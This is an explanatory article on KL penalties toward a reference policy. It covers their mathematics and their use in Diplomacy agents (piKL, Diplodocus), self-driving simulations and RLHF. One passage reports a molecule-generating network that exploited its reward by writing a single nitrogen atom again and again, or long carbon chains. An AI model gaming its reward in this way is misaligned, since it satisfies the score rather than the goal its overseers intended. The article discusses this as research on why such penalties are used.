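# The KL penalty in game-playing agents and in RLHF: what carries over

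## What is a KL penalty toward a reference policy?

A KL penalty is a term in an AI system's training objective that lowers the system's score the further its behavior departs from that of a fixed reference system. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. Researchers have used the penalty in games such as Diplomacy to build agents that play well and still play like people. They also use it in training chatbots, to keep a language model near an earlier version of itself while training pushes it toward responses people prefer. The formula is nearly identical in the two settings, but the reward and the reference come from different sources.

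Both fields describe the system as a *policy*, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. For a chess program, the situation is the position on the board and the actions are the legal moves. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text it has written so far, and the actions are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). The model writes a response by repeatedly drawing a token according to these probabilities. A *reward* is a number that scores the outcome, and *reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error to raise its average reward.

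There are two obvious ways to train a policy to play a game. Imitation learning uses records of human play to train the policy to predict what a person would do. In self-play, the agent learns by playing against copies of itself and needs no human examples. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) write in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that imitation tends to play worse than the experts it copies, while self-play becomes very strong but plays in a style that people find hard to follow. Their method, piKL, searches for strong moves under a KL penalty toward an imitation policy, which they call the anchor policy.

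A chatbot's responses have no final score to learn from, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds one from human judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps used to make OpenAI's InstructGPT models. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate good responses written by hired labelers, using about 13,000 prompts. In the second, labelers ranked alternative responses to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and a network called the *reward model* learned to predict their preferences. In the third, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model wrote responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores. The KL penalty is applied in this third step, and the reference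 policy is usually the supervised fine-tuned model.

The usual assumption, set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), is that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁))), where r is the reward that the reward model assigns. Equal rewards mean an even split, and a gap of 1 means that about 73% of judgments favor the higher-scoring response. Training picks the reward model under which the labelers' recorded choices are most probable. Only gaps between rewards matter, because adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged.

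### KL divergence and its two directions

Write π for the policy in training and π0 for the reference policy. In a given situation, the KL divergence of π from π0 is

KL(π‖π0) = Σₐ π(a) · log( π(a) / π0(a) )

The KL divergence of π from π0 is the average, over actions drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of the action's probability under π to its probability under π0. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Practitioners often call it "KL distance", but Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is not formally a distance. For example, swapping the two policies changes its value.

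Suppose there are two actions, and the reference policy takes one of them 1% of the time while the trained policy takes it half the time. Then KL(π‖π0) is 1.61 nats and KL(π0‖π) is 0.64 nats. KL(π‖π0) averages over the trained policy's actions, so it grows large when that policy often takes an action the reference rarely takes, and it becomes infinite if the reference never takes it. KL(π0‖π) averages over the reference's actions, so it grows large when the trained policy almost never takes an action the reference often takes. Papers on language models call KL(π‖π0) the reverse KL and KL(π0‖π) the forward KL. The usual RLHF penalty is the reverse KL, which is convenient because software can estimate it from the responses the model already generates during training. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used this penalty as of 2026.

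GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that a flexible model can match a target distribution with many peaks by minimizing either reverse or forward KL. Textbooks call minimizing reverse KL "mode seeking", meaning that it settles on one peak, and minimizing forward KL "mass covering", meaning that it spreads over all of them. These descriptions hold for models too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. In training with a KL penalty, they find that the number of good answers the trained model still produces depends mainly on the rewards, the reference probabilities and the strength of the penalty.

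### The objective and its optimum

With u(a) for the reward of action a, penalized training looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = average of u(a) under π − λ · KL(π‖π0)

The *penalty coefficient* λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. RLHF papers usually write it as β.

This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation takes a few lines. Define a new policy

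π*(a) = π0(a) · exp(u(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σₐ π0(a) · exp(u(a)/λ)

The constant Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives u(a) = λ · log(π*(a)/π0(a)) + λ · log Z. Put this in place of u(a) in the objective, and the terms containing π0 cancel:

J(π) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π‖π*)

The term λ · log Z does not depend on π. The other term is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly λ times its divergence from π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, stresses that the proof needs no calculus, only the fact that KL divergence cannot be negative. If there are infinitely many actions, Z must also be finite, which it always is when the rewards have an upper limit.

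The formula is older than RLHF. Dymetman traces it through work on control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) and on reinforcement learning by Ziebart (2010). He says researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

What the formula describes is a reweighting of the reference policy. Each action keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Comparing two actions a and b makes Z drop out:

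log( π*(a)/π*(b) ) = log( π0(a)/π0(b) ) + ( u(a) − u(b) )/λ

The odds of a over b are therefore multiplied by e for every λ by which a's reward exceeds b's. Two actions with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference, whatever the value of λ, and an action that the reference never takes keeps probability zero, however high its reward. When λ is very large, the policy stays close to π0, and as λ shrinks toward zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward action among those the reference sometimes takes. Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the policy, so it doesn't matter that human comparisons leave that constant undetermined.

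Rafailov and colleagues also solved the formula for the rewards, which π* and π0 determine up to a constant. A policy can therefore serve as a reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization, uses this to fit the policy directly to human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its target is the same penalized optimum.

### A worked example

An agent chooses among three actions, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. C is rare and apparently excellent. The optimal policy at several values of λ is as follows.

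| Penalty coefficient λ | A | B | C | KL(π*‖π0) in nats | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.25 |
| 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 4.20 | 0.96 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.61 | 1.00 |

At λ = 1 the policy changes little, and C's probability rises only from 1% to 2%. At λ = 0.1 the factor for C is exp(10), about 22,000, compared with about 7 for A and 20 for B, so C gets 95% of the probability. The penalty still subtracts 0.42 from the objective, but the reward rises by more than that.

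Most of the change happens over a narrow range of λ. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, two actions become equally likely when λ equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in the logarithms of their reference probabilities. For A and C this is 0.8/4.25, or about 0.19. The optimal policy favors the common action above that value and the rare one below it, so a modest change in λ can reverse which action dominates.

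A small λ also turns mild preferences into near-certain choices. If the rewards came from a reward model of the kind described above, a gap of 0.8 would mean that people prefer C to A about 69% of the time, but the optimal policy at λ = 0.1 chooses C 43 times as often as A.

That is good if C's reward of 1.0 is correct, because the policy at λ = 0.1 has then found a rare and valuable action and raised its average reward fourfold. If the 1.0 is a mistake and C is worth nothing, the true average reward is 0.23 for both the reference policy and the policy at λ = 1, but 0.01 for the policy at λ = 0.1. The KL divergence is 4.2 nats in both cases, because the only property of an action that affects the penalty is how unusual it is under the reference.

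### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. The reference policy π0 is the prior, the factor exp(u(a)/λ) acts as the evidence by giving more weight to responses with higher reward, and π* is the posterior. The match is exact in a case they describe, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and λ is 1. Then π* is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

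On this reading, λ sets the weight of the evidence. Dividing the reward by 0.1 is the same as raising exp(u(a)) to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had given the same verdict. In the three-action example, the prior odds are 70 to 1 for A over C. At λ = 0.1, the reward favors C by about 2,980 to 1, so the posterior odds are 43 to 1 for C.

Korbak and colleagues use this picture to explain why training needs the penalty. Without it, the objective is the average reward. Moving probability from any response to a higher-scoring one always raises that average, so the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This happens even when the reward is perfectly accurate and the training explores every possible text. Researchers have observed the symptoms in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation, where text becomes repetitive,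 less fluent and less varied. Korbak and colleagues argue that a full spread of responses is useful even in translation, where a user may want only the best one, because the spread also provides a measure of the model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often poor.

It is less clear how well the penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalized optimum gives some probability to every action the reference allows, and concludes that collapse cannot occur, but that probability may be negligible. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that if two responses start out equally likely, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one more than 10⁴³ times likelier than the other at λ = 0.001, a setting they describe as common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure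 toward collapse to the average-reward term itself, which the penalty only counteracts, and only with careful tuning. These calculations are compatible with those of Korbak and colleagues. The penalty preserves variety if λ is large relative to the gaps in reward, but the Bayesian reading, as its proponents concede, gives little guidance on choosing λ. That reading also takes the reward as given, so in the example the posterior for C is 95% whether or not C deserves its score.

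### From whole responses to single tokens

In RLHF the "action" is an entire response, and there are far too many possible responses to list. The KL divergence nevertheless breaks up into manageable pieces. A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models is a sum over tokens:

log( π(y)/π0(y) ) = Σₜ log( π(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π0(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

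Now average over responses drawn from π. At each position, hold the earlier tokens fixed and average over the next one. The result is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at that point. Hence

KL(π‖π0) = average over y from π of Σₜ KL( π(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π0(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) proves line by line that the divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of its per-token divergences. The earlier tokens must come from π. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) explains that the direction of the divergence determines which model generates them.

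A large difference between the trained policy π and the reference π0 adds little to the KL divergence if it occurs after tokens that π rarely chooses. Suppose a response has two tokens, and π opens with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, while π0 splits evenly. The first token contributes 0.37 nats. After "yes" the two models agree completely. After "no" they differ by 0.51 nats, but π chooses "no" only a tenth of the time, so the second token adds just 0.05 nats, for a total of 0.42.

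*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes training in which the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty applies at every token, so small differences add up. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens, more than the 4.2 nats from raising C from 1% to 95%.

Software does not always apply the penalty in the formula. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, examined programs that estimate the KL divergence from sampled text and then differentiate the estimate to decide how to adjust the model. An estimate can be right on average while its derivative is wrong. For the simplest estimate, the log ratio, the derivative averages to zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. A popular, less noisy estimate gives the derivative of the forward KL, KL(π0‖π), instead of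 the reverse. Training then has a different optimum, λ · π0(a)/(Λ − u(a)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-action example at λ = 0.1, this penalty would give C 87% of the probability instead of 95%.

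## What does a penalty toward human play do for game-playing agents?

An agent can reach superhuman strength in chess by self-play alone. Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Self-play in such games heads toward a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one for each player, where no player can gain by switching policy while the other keeps theirs. All equilibria of such a game have the same value, and in a balanced game a player who follows one will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. The agent therefore doesn't need to know how people play.

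Games that call for cooperation can have many equilibria, and a policy from one may do badly among players who follow another. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both stable conventions, but a driver has to use the one everybody else uses. Self-play may settle on either. A KL penalty toward human play draws the agent to the conventions people follow, and in Diplomacy it has also made agents stronger.

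### Conventions that people do not share

In Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of a map of Europe. They write orders for their units and reveal them simultaneously. A unit may attack a neighboring area or support another unit's move, including one by another player's unit. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centers, which is very hard without help. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

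*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two players who want to attack a third. They must settle which unit attacks and which supports it, and the support order works only if it matches the attack exactly. Either arrangement is stable once both players expect it, but an agent that has learned one will fail among players who use the other.

The same researchers built DORA, an agent that learns Diplomacy without any human games. On each turn, one network proposes up to 50 sets of orders for every player, and a second network estimates how well each player would be doing after a given combination of orders. DORA then approximates a Nash equilibrium for that single turn and plays its part of it, and both networks train on the result. An extra search step tries local changes to the best orders to find moves the first network would not propose.

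In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games. In the seven-player game, its results depended on the other players. Each entry in the table is the average score of one copy of the row's agent against six copies of the column's agent. Seven equally strong players would each average 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent that searches for an equilibrium using networks trained on human games. HumanDNVI-NPU is trained with deep Nash value iteration (DNVI), a method close to DORA's, but starts from networks trained on human games.

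| One copy of | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six HumanDNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scored below average among SearchBots, and a lone SearchBot scored almost nothing among DORAs. Two DORAs from separate training runs also did poorly against each other. One copy scored 3.2% or 7.5% against six copies of the other, depending on which was outnumbered. Both runs used the same rules and training method, so Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that they had converged on different equilibria.

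Starting from human games made a large difference, as the 36.3% shows. But the researchers got their best results only when they also froze the human-trained network that proposes orders during training games and stopped training early. Both measures limit how far an agent can move from human play, though neither is a KL penalty.

### Tree search as an implicit KL penalty

A widely used method for chess and Go already contains something close to a KL penalty. Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations from the current position, one simulated line at a time. At each position in a line, it picks the action with the highest value of

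Q(a) + c · π0(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

Q(a) is the estimated reward of action a, π0(a) is the probability that a policy network gives it, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries from that position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, a bonus for actions with high probability under the network. After a fixed number of simulations, the program chooses each move with probability n(a)/N.

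Each visit to an action lowers its bonus, so the search moves on to other actions until the sums even out at some common value Λ. Ignoring the +1 and writing π(a) for n(a)/N gives

π(a) = λ · π0(a) / (Λ − Q(a)), with λ = c/√N

This is the optimum under a forward KL penalty, the same penalty that Tang and Munos found in some RLHF software. Jacob and colleagues take the general result from Grill and others (2020). With a large c, the program plays like the policy network, and with a very small c, it plays the move with the highest estimated value.

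Programs such as AlphaZero learn the prior π0 from self-play. Jacob and colleagues instead used a network that imitates people, so the penalty pulls the program toward human play. For chess, they used the existing Maia models, each trained on roughly 10 million online games between players of similar rating. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. They measured how often the program's top choice matched the human player's move, using 50 simulations per move.

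| Players to predict | Imitation alone | Imitation with search, best c |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The standard errors are about 0.1 points or less, so the gains are small but mostly well outside the noise. The gains are larger for stronger players, whose moves are also best predicted with a smaller c. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan further ahead and respond to smaller differences in value, which a network that picks moves without searching cannot fully reproduce. The anchor can also be too weak. At the smallest c they tried, accuracy for the 1900-rated players fell to 52.4%, below that of imitation alone.

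Search also made the programs much stronger. With some settings, they won more than 90% of games against the imitation network and still predicted human moves better than it did. The researchers did not test the programs against people.

### piKL-Hedge

Tree search of this kind assumes that players take turns and can see the whole position. In Diplomacy, players move simultaneously, so the value of an order depends on the orders the other players choose at the same moment. The usual solution is to simulate the turn many times and let every player adjust. In an algorithm called Hedge, each player draws an action in each round, then calculates how every available action would have done against the actions the others drew. Hedge chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/κ), where Q(a) is the average of these results for a so far and κ shrinks over the rounds, so players increasingly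 favor actions that have done well. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's average policy converges to a Nash equilibrium.

piKL-Hedge, the version that Jacob and colleagues introduced, adds the anchor to this rule:

π(a) ∝ exp( (Q(a) + λ · log π0(a)) / (κ + λ) )

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". With λ = 0, the rule is ordinary Hedge. As κ shrinks toward zero with λ fixed, the rule approaches π0(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the closed-form optimum for a reverse KL penalty. Here, the rewards in that formula depend on the other players, who are adjusting their policies under their own penalties. A solution is therefore an equilibrium of a modified game, in which each player's payoff is the original reward minus λ times the KL divergence from that player's anchor.

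A penalty toward human play can determine which convention players settle on. In a simple coordination game, two players each choose Left or Right, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. People choose Left 90% of the time, and the penalty pulls both players toward that frequency. Without a penalty, always Left and always Right are both equilibria, and self-play could end at either. With a penalty of weight λ, a player's odds of choosing Left are 9 · exp((2p − 1)/λ), where p is the probability that the other player chooses Left. At λ = 0.2, the only equilibrium has both players choosing Left more than 99.9% of the time, which is more consistent than human play. At λ = 0.1, however, there is also an equilibrium in which both almost always choose Right, because the reward for matching outweighs the penalty for departing from human play.

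Jacob and colleagues prove two theorems about piKL-Hedge. The first limits how far a player's average policy π̄ can be from the anchor after T rounds:

KL(π̄‖π0) ≤ (1/λ) · (R/T + D)

D is the range of possible rewards. R is the player's regret, the total by which the player has fallen short of the best fixed policy in hindsight, with penalties counted. Regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so R/T goes to zero and the limit on divergence becomes D/λ. This is because a player can always return to the anchor at no penalty, and leaving it can gain at most D, so the penalty for a divergence above D/λ would exceed any possible gain.

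This theorem holds for any number of players, but its limit on KL divergence from the anchor is weak when λ is small. In a game scored from 0 to 1, the limit is 10 nats at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001. Always choosing an action that the anchor takes one time in a million gives a divergence of only 13.8 nats, so the 1,000-nat limit rules out almost nothing.

The other theorem concerns the quality of play in two-player zero-sum games. The average policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, in which neither player could gain more than λβ by switching policies. β is log(1/p), where p is the anchor's smallest probability for any available action. If λβ differs between the players, the larger value applies. The proof starts from the exact equilibrium of the penalized game. A player who leaves it gains nothing once penalties are counted, and the penalty for any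 policy is at most λβ, so the gain in plain reward cannot exceed λβ.

If the anchor's rarest action has a probability of 1%, β is 4.6, so a player can gain at most 0.46 by switching at λ = 0.1 and about 0.005 at λ = 0.001. A large λ guarantees closeness to human play and a small one guarantees near-equilibrium play. If the anchor gives some action a probability of zero, β is infinite and near-equilibrium play is no longer guaranteed.

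If the anchor is uniform, so that every action is equally likely, piKL-Hedge converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which all players make mistakes but large mistakes are exponentially less likely than small ones. A human anchor adds information about which mistakes and good moves people tend to make.

### Results in Diplomacy

The second theorem does not cover seven-player Diplomacy, so the evidence for piKL there comes from experiments. On each turn, the program took up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from an imitation policy, which also served as the anchor. A value network trained on human games estimated the outcomes. Jacob and colleagues tested how well each agent predicted orders in 226 human games held out from training. They also had each agent play 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy.

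At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and about 6% in prediction accuracy. Search without a penalty considered the same human-like candidate orders but predicted people less accurately, so limiting an agent to moves that people might make does not by itself make it choose among them as people do. DORA and HumanDNVI-NPU were less accurate still, predicting 29.1% and 37.8% of unit orders.

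A penalty for departing from human play raises the score in these tests because the other players resemble people, and an agent that expects human conventions can better predict what they will do. Unpenalized search computes an equilibrium among players who all optimize freely, which isn't how these opponents play. In a single-player problem with accurate rewards, the penalty could only lower the reward of the best policy.

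piKL's advantage over unpenalized search was smaller against a mix of agents. Jacob and colleagues filled the seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents, some human-like and some equilibrium-seeking. piKL at λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, and the same kind of search without the penalty averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Imitation alone averaged 7.9%, so most of the strength in this pool came from search, and the penalty added a little.

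The researchers found similar benefits in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, where an agent penalized for departing from the imitation policy scored much higher than that policy and was at least as accurate. They used the reverse KL for piKL-Hedge mainly because it simplified the proofs and the programming. In their experience, the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having a reasonable one.

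### Modeling other players separately

In piKL, a single λ determines both how human-like the agent expects the other players to be and how human-like its own play is. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) separates the two with an algorithm called DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), which draws a new λ for each player in every round of the simulated turn. After the first turn of a game, λ is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. A player with λ = 0.1 stays close to common human moves, while one with λ = 0.0001 mostly plays for reward. When the simulation ends, the agent chooses its own orders using λ = 0.0001. On the first turn it uses higher values, including 0.01 for itself, which makes its openings more varied and more human-like.

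In the Left–Right game, this removes the problem with small values of λ. A player with λ = 0.5 would choose Left 55% of the time even against someone who always chose Right. An agent that expects to be paired with that player does better by choosing Left, however small its own λ. The penalty now shapes the agent's expectations about other people more than its own choices, so the agent can play almost entirely for reward and still follow the human convention.

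A simpler way to use knowledge of human play is to find the best response to the imitation policy. The researchers trained BRBot this way, with no penalty, against opponents who follow the imitation policy almost exactly. Imitation policies blunder more often than people do, so an agent trained against them learns to count on mistakes that human players will not make. DiL-piKL makes very bad moves less likely in its model of other players, because even modeled players with a high λ give some weight to reward.

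The team then put DiL-piKL inside a self-play training loop like DORA's, with the anchor fixed throughout. The value network therefore learned to estimate the value of positions under competent and fairly human play. They trained two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus. During training, the simulated players had a λ of either 0.0001 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low, and either 0.01 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-High.

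The researchers tested the agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Every game had six people and one agent, all anonymous, and each of four agents played 50 games. The table ranks participants who played at least five games by Elo, a rating that accounts for the strength of the opponents and the starting position. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Participant | Elo rank | Average score | Games |
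|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Two people had higher averages than either version of Diplodocus, but one played two games and the other only one. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too large to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or to separate it clearly from BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so the tournament is much better evidence that self-play without human data does poorly among people. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

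A separate test against other programs gave a clearer comparison between Diplodocus and BRBot. In games with players drawn from a pool of mostly human-like agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, BRBot scored 18%, and DORA scored 13%, all with standard errors of about one percentage point.

Three expert players also reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which agent had played in each. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. Two put Diplodocus-Low first, but the third rated it "very weak". One expert wrote that DORA seemed to misjudge what humans were likely to do.

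### Starting from human play is not enough

The Diplodocus experiments tested whether self-play still needs a penalty toward human play when it starts from an imitation policy, which already reflects human conventions. DNVI, an agent trained with the DORA team's method, started from networks that imitated people and then trained by self-play with no penalty. Diplodocus also started from human-imitation networks, so the main difference was its penalty toward human play.

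During training, the researchers measured how often each agent's policy predicted the human move in about 630 held-out games, and how well the agent scored against six copies of HedgeBot, a human-like agent that searches with ordinary Hedge. Diplodocus-High kept its prediction accuracy high while its score rose substantially. DNVI drifted away from human play, as DORA did, and ended far behind Diplodocus-High on both measures.

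An initial policy affects where training begins, but nothing in ordinary self-play keeps the agent near that policy if a different convention works among its copies. As the copies change together, a new convention can become the best response to itself. The penalty applies throughout training, so a departure from human play is favored only if it increases reward by more than it increases the penalty.

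Freezing the network that proposes human-like orders partly substituted for the penalty. A retrained agent with this network frozen scored 20% in the pool of programs, compared with 15% for DNVI and 28–29% for Diplodocus. Throughout its training games, it chose among human-like candidate moves without a penalty on its choices.

A KL penalty in a game-playing agent can also serve purposes other than compatibility with people. AlphaStar, DeepMind's expert-level agent for the video game StarCraft II, was penalized during self-play for diverging from a policy trained on human games. DeepMind used this penalty to help exploration and preserve a variety of strategies.

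### From board games to driving

Driving resembles Diplomacy in that drivers have separate goals but need shared conventions to reach them safely. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated cars by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and 0 otherwise. Cars that crashed or left the road dropped out of the simulation. In one version, the researchers added a forward KL penalty toward an imitation policy based on 30 minutes of human driving. They called this method human-regularized PPO because it builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

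The policies trained with and without the penalty performed similarly when they controlled every car in the 200 training scenes. Both reached their destinations about 93% of the time, and the collision rates were 4.0% without the penalty and 3.0% with it. This test did not show how poorly the unpenalized policy fitted in with human traffic. When the policy controlled one car and the others replayed recorded human driving, the collision rate rose to 24.2% without the penalty, but only to 10.1% with it.

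During training, the KL divergence between the imitation policy and the unpenalized policy kept growing, even after the penalized and unpenalized policies had reached similar rewards. With the penalty, the divergence stayed small. In 10,000 scenes not used in training, the penalized policy had a 14.7% collision rate among replayed human drivers, about the same as the imitation policy, but it reached its destination 76% of the time, compared with 44% for the imitation policy.

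Two years later, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They used a faster simulator to give each policy 20 billion steps of self-play, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, and varied the amount of human data used for the anchor. The reward was again simple, with 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The table shows how often the trained policy had each kind of failure among replayed human traffic in 10,000 new scenes. A collision is "at fault" if the controlled car caused it, which excludes, for example, being hit from behind by a replayed car.

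| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 2.1% ± 0.5% | 2.7% ± 0.5% | 0.6% ± 0.2% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% ± 0.4% | 3.9% ± 0.6% | 1.4% ± 0.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% ± 0.3% | 2.0% ± 0.4% | 1.4% ± 0.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% ± 0.2% | 1.6% ± 0.4% | 1.2% ± 0.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% ± 0.3% | 1.4% ± 0.4% | 1.1% ± 0.3% |

A penalty based on 30 minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little difference to the collision rate. The best imitation-based system in the comparison, trained on 52 days of driving, had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. But cars left the road about twice as often with the penalty, so the overall success rate barely changed, from 96.7% without human data to 96.8% with 30 minutes of it.

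The remaining at-fault collisions were also milder. With the penalty, the share involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. In videos of the simulations, penalized cars kept a greater distance from others and yielded at intersections. They also took longer to arrive, averaging 64 time steps per trip instead of 38. Reinforcement learning usually favors reaching a goal sooner, and the simple reward had no term for driving at a normal human pace.

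These tests use recordings in place of people, and a recorded driver cannot brake or swerve in response to the agent. On 200 especially difficult scenes, the penalized policies' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. The researchers leave open how well these results would transfer to real roads.

In both driving studies, self-play corrected some of the anchor's faults. In the 2024 work, replaying the recorded human actions in the simulator sent cars off the road more than 12% of the time because of noise in the data. The penalized policy left the road 2% to 4% of the time. A car that left the road lost the reward for arriving, so training could override that part of the anchor. The policy also got habits from the anchor that the reward left out, such as keeping a comfortable distance. Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that, unlike researchers working on games, they had no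 access to the true reward and relied on imitation to fill in what was missing. They say it is unclear whether a KL penalty can do that.

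## What job does the penalty have in RLHF, and how does that differ from games?

OpenAI was applying the KL penalty to language models in 2019, two years before Jacob and colleagues introduced piKL, and had taken the idea from work on generating music. Researchers in that line of work wanted a safeguard against rewards they did not fully trust. Jacob and colleagues came to the penalty through tree search, in games where the rules determine who has won. They wanted agents that play like people, and the rules do not reward that.

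### From melodies to summaries

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) started with a network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of its notes fell in passages that repeated one note too often. The researchers turned advice from a composition textbook, such as staying in key, into rewards and trained a copy of the network to earn them. They knew these rules didn't fully describe good music, so they also penalized the copy's KL divergence from the original network. Their objective was the average reward divided by λ, minus KL(π‖π0), which has the same optimum as the penalized objective in RLHF.

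Earlier researchers had often started reinforcement learning from a network trained on data and then let the rewards overwrite what it had learned. Jaques and colleagues reproduced this by training one copy on the music rules alone. The original network gave that copy's notes a typical probability of 0.026, about what notes picked at random would get. Copies trained with the penalty as well stayed closer to the original. They almost never repeated notes excessively, and listeners in an online study preferred their melodies to the original network's.

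A second experiment in the same paper is an early case of a model exploiting its reward. The network wrote chemical formulas and was rewarded for valid molecules that resemble drugs and are easy to make. It learned to score well by writing a single nitrogen atom again and again, or a long chain of carbon atoms. The researchers added penalties for both, but the final model still favored simple, carbon-rich molecules, and its average on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues point out that carbon is very common in the original network's output, so the KL penalty did little to discourage it.

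*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) combined the penalty with a reward model trained on human choices, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two of the tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and labelers picked the best of four continuations. After training on 5,000 such choices, the model's cheerful continuations beat the original model's 88% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained larger models to summarize Reddit posts, with a penalty toward a model that imitated human-written summaries. InstructGPT used the same kind of penalty in 2022.

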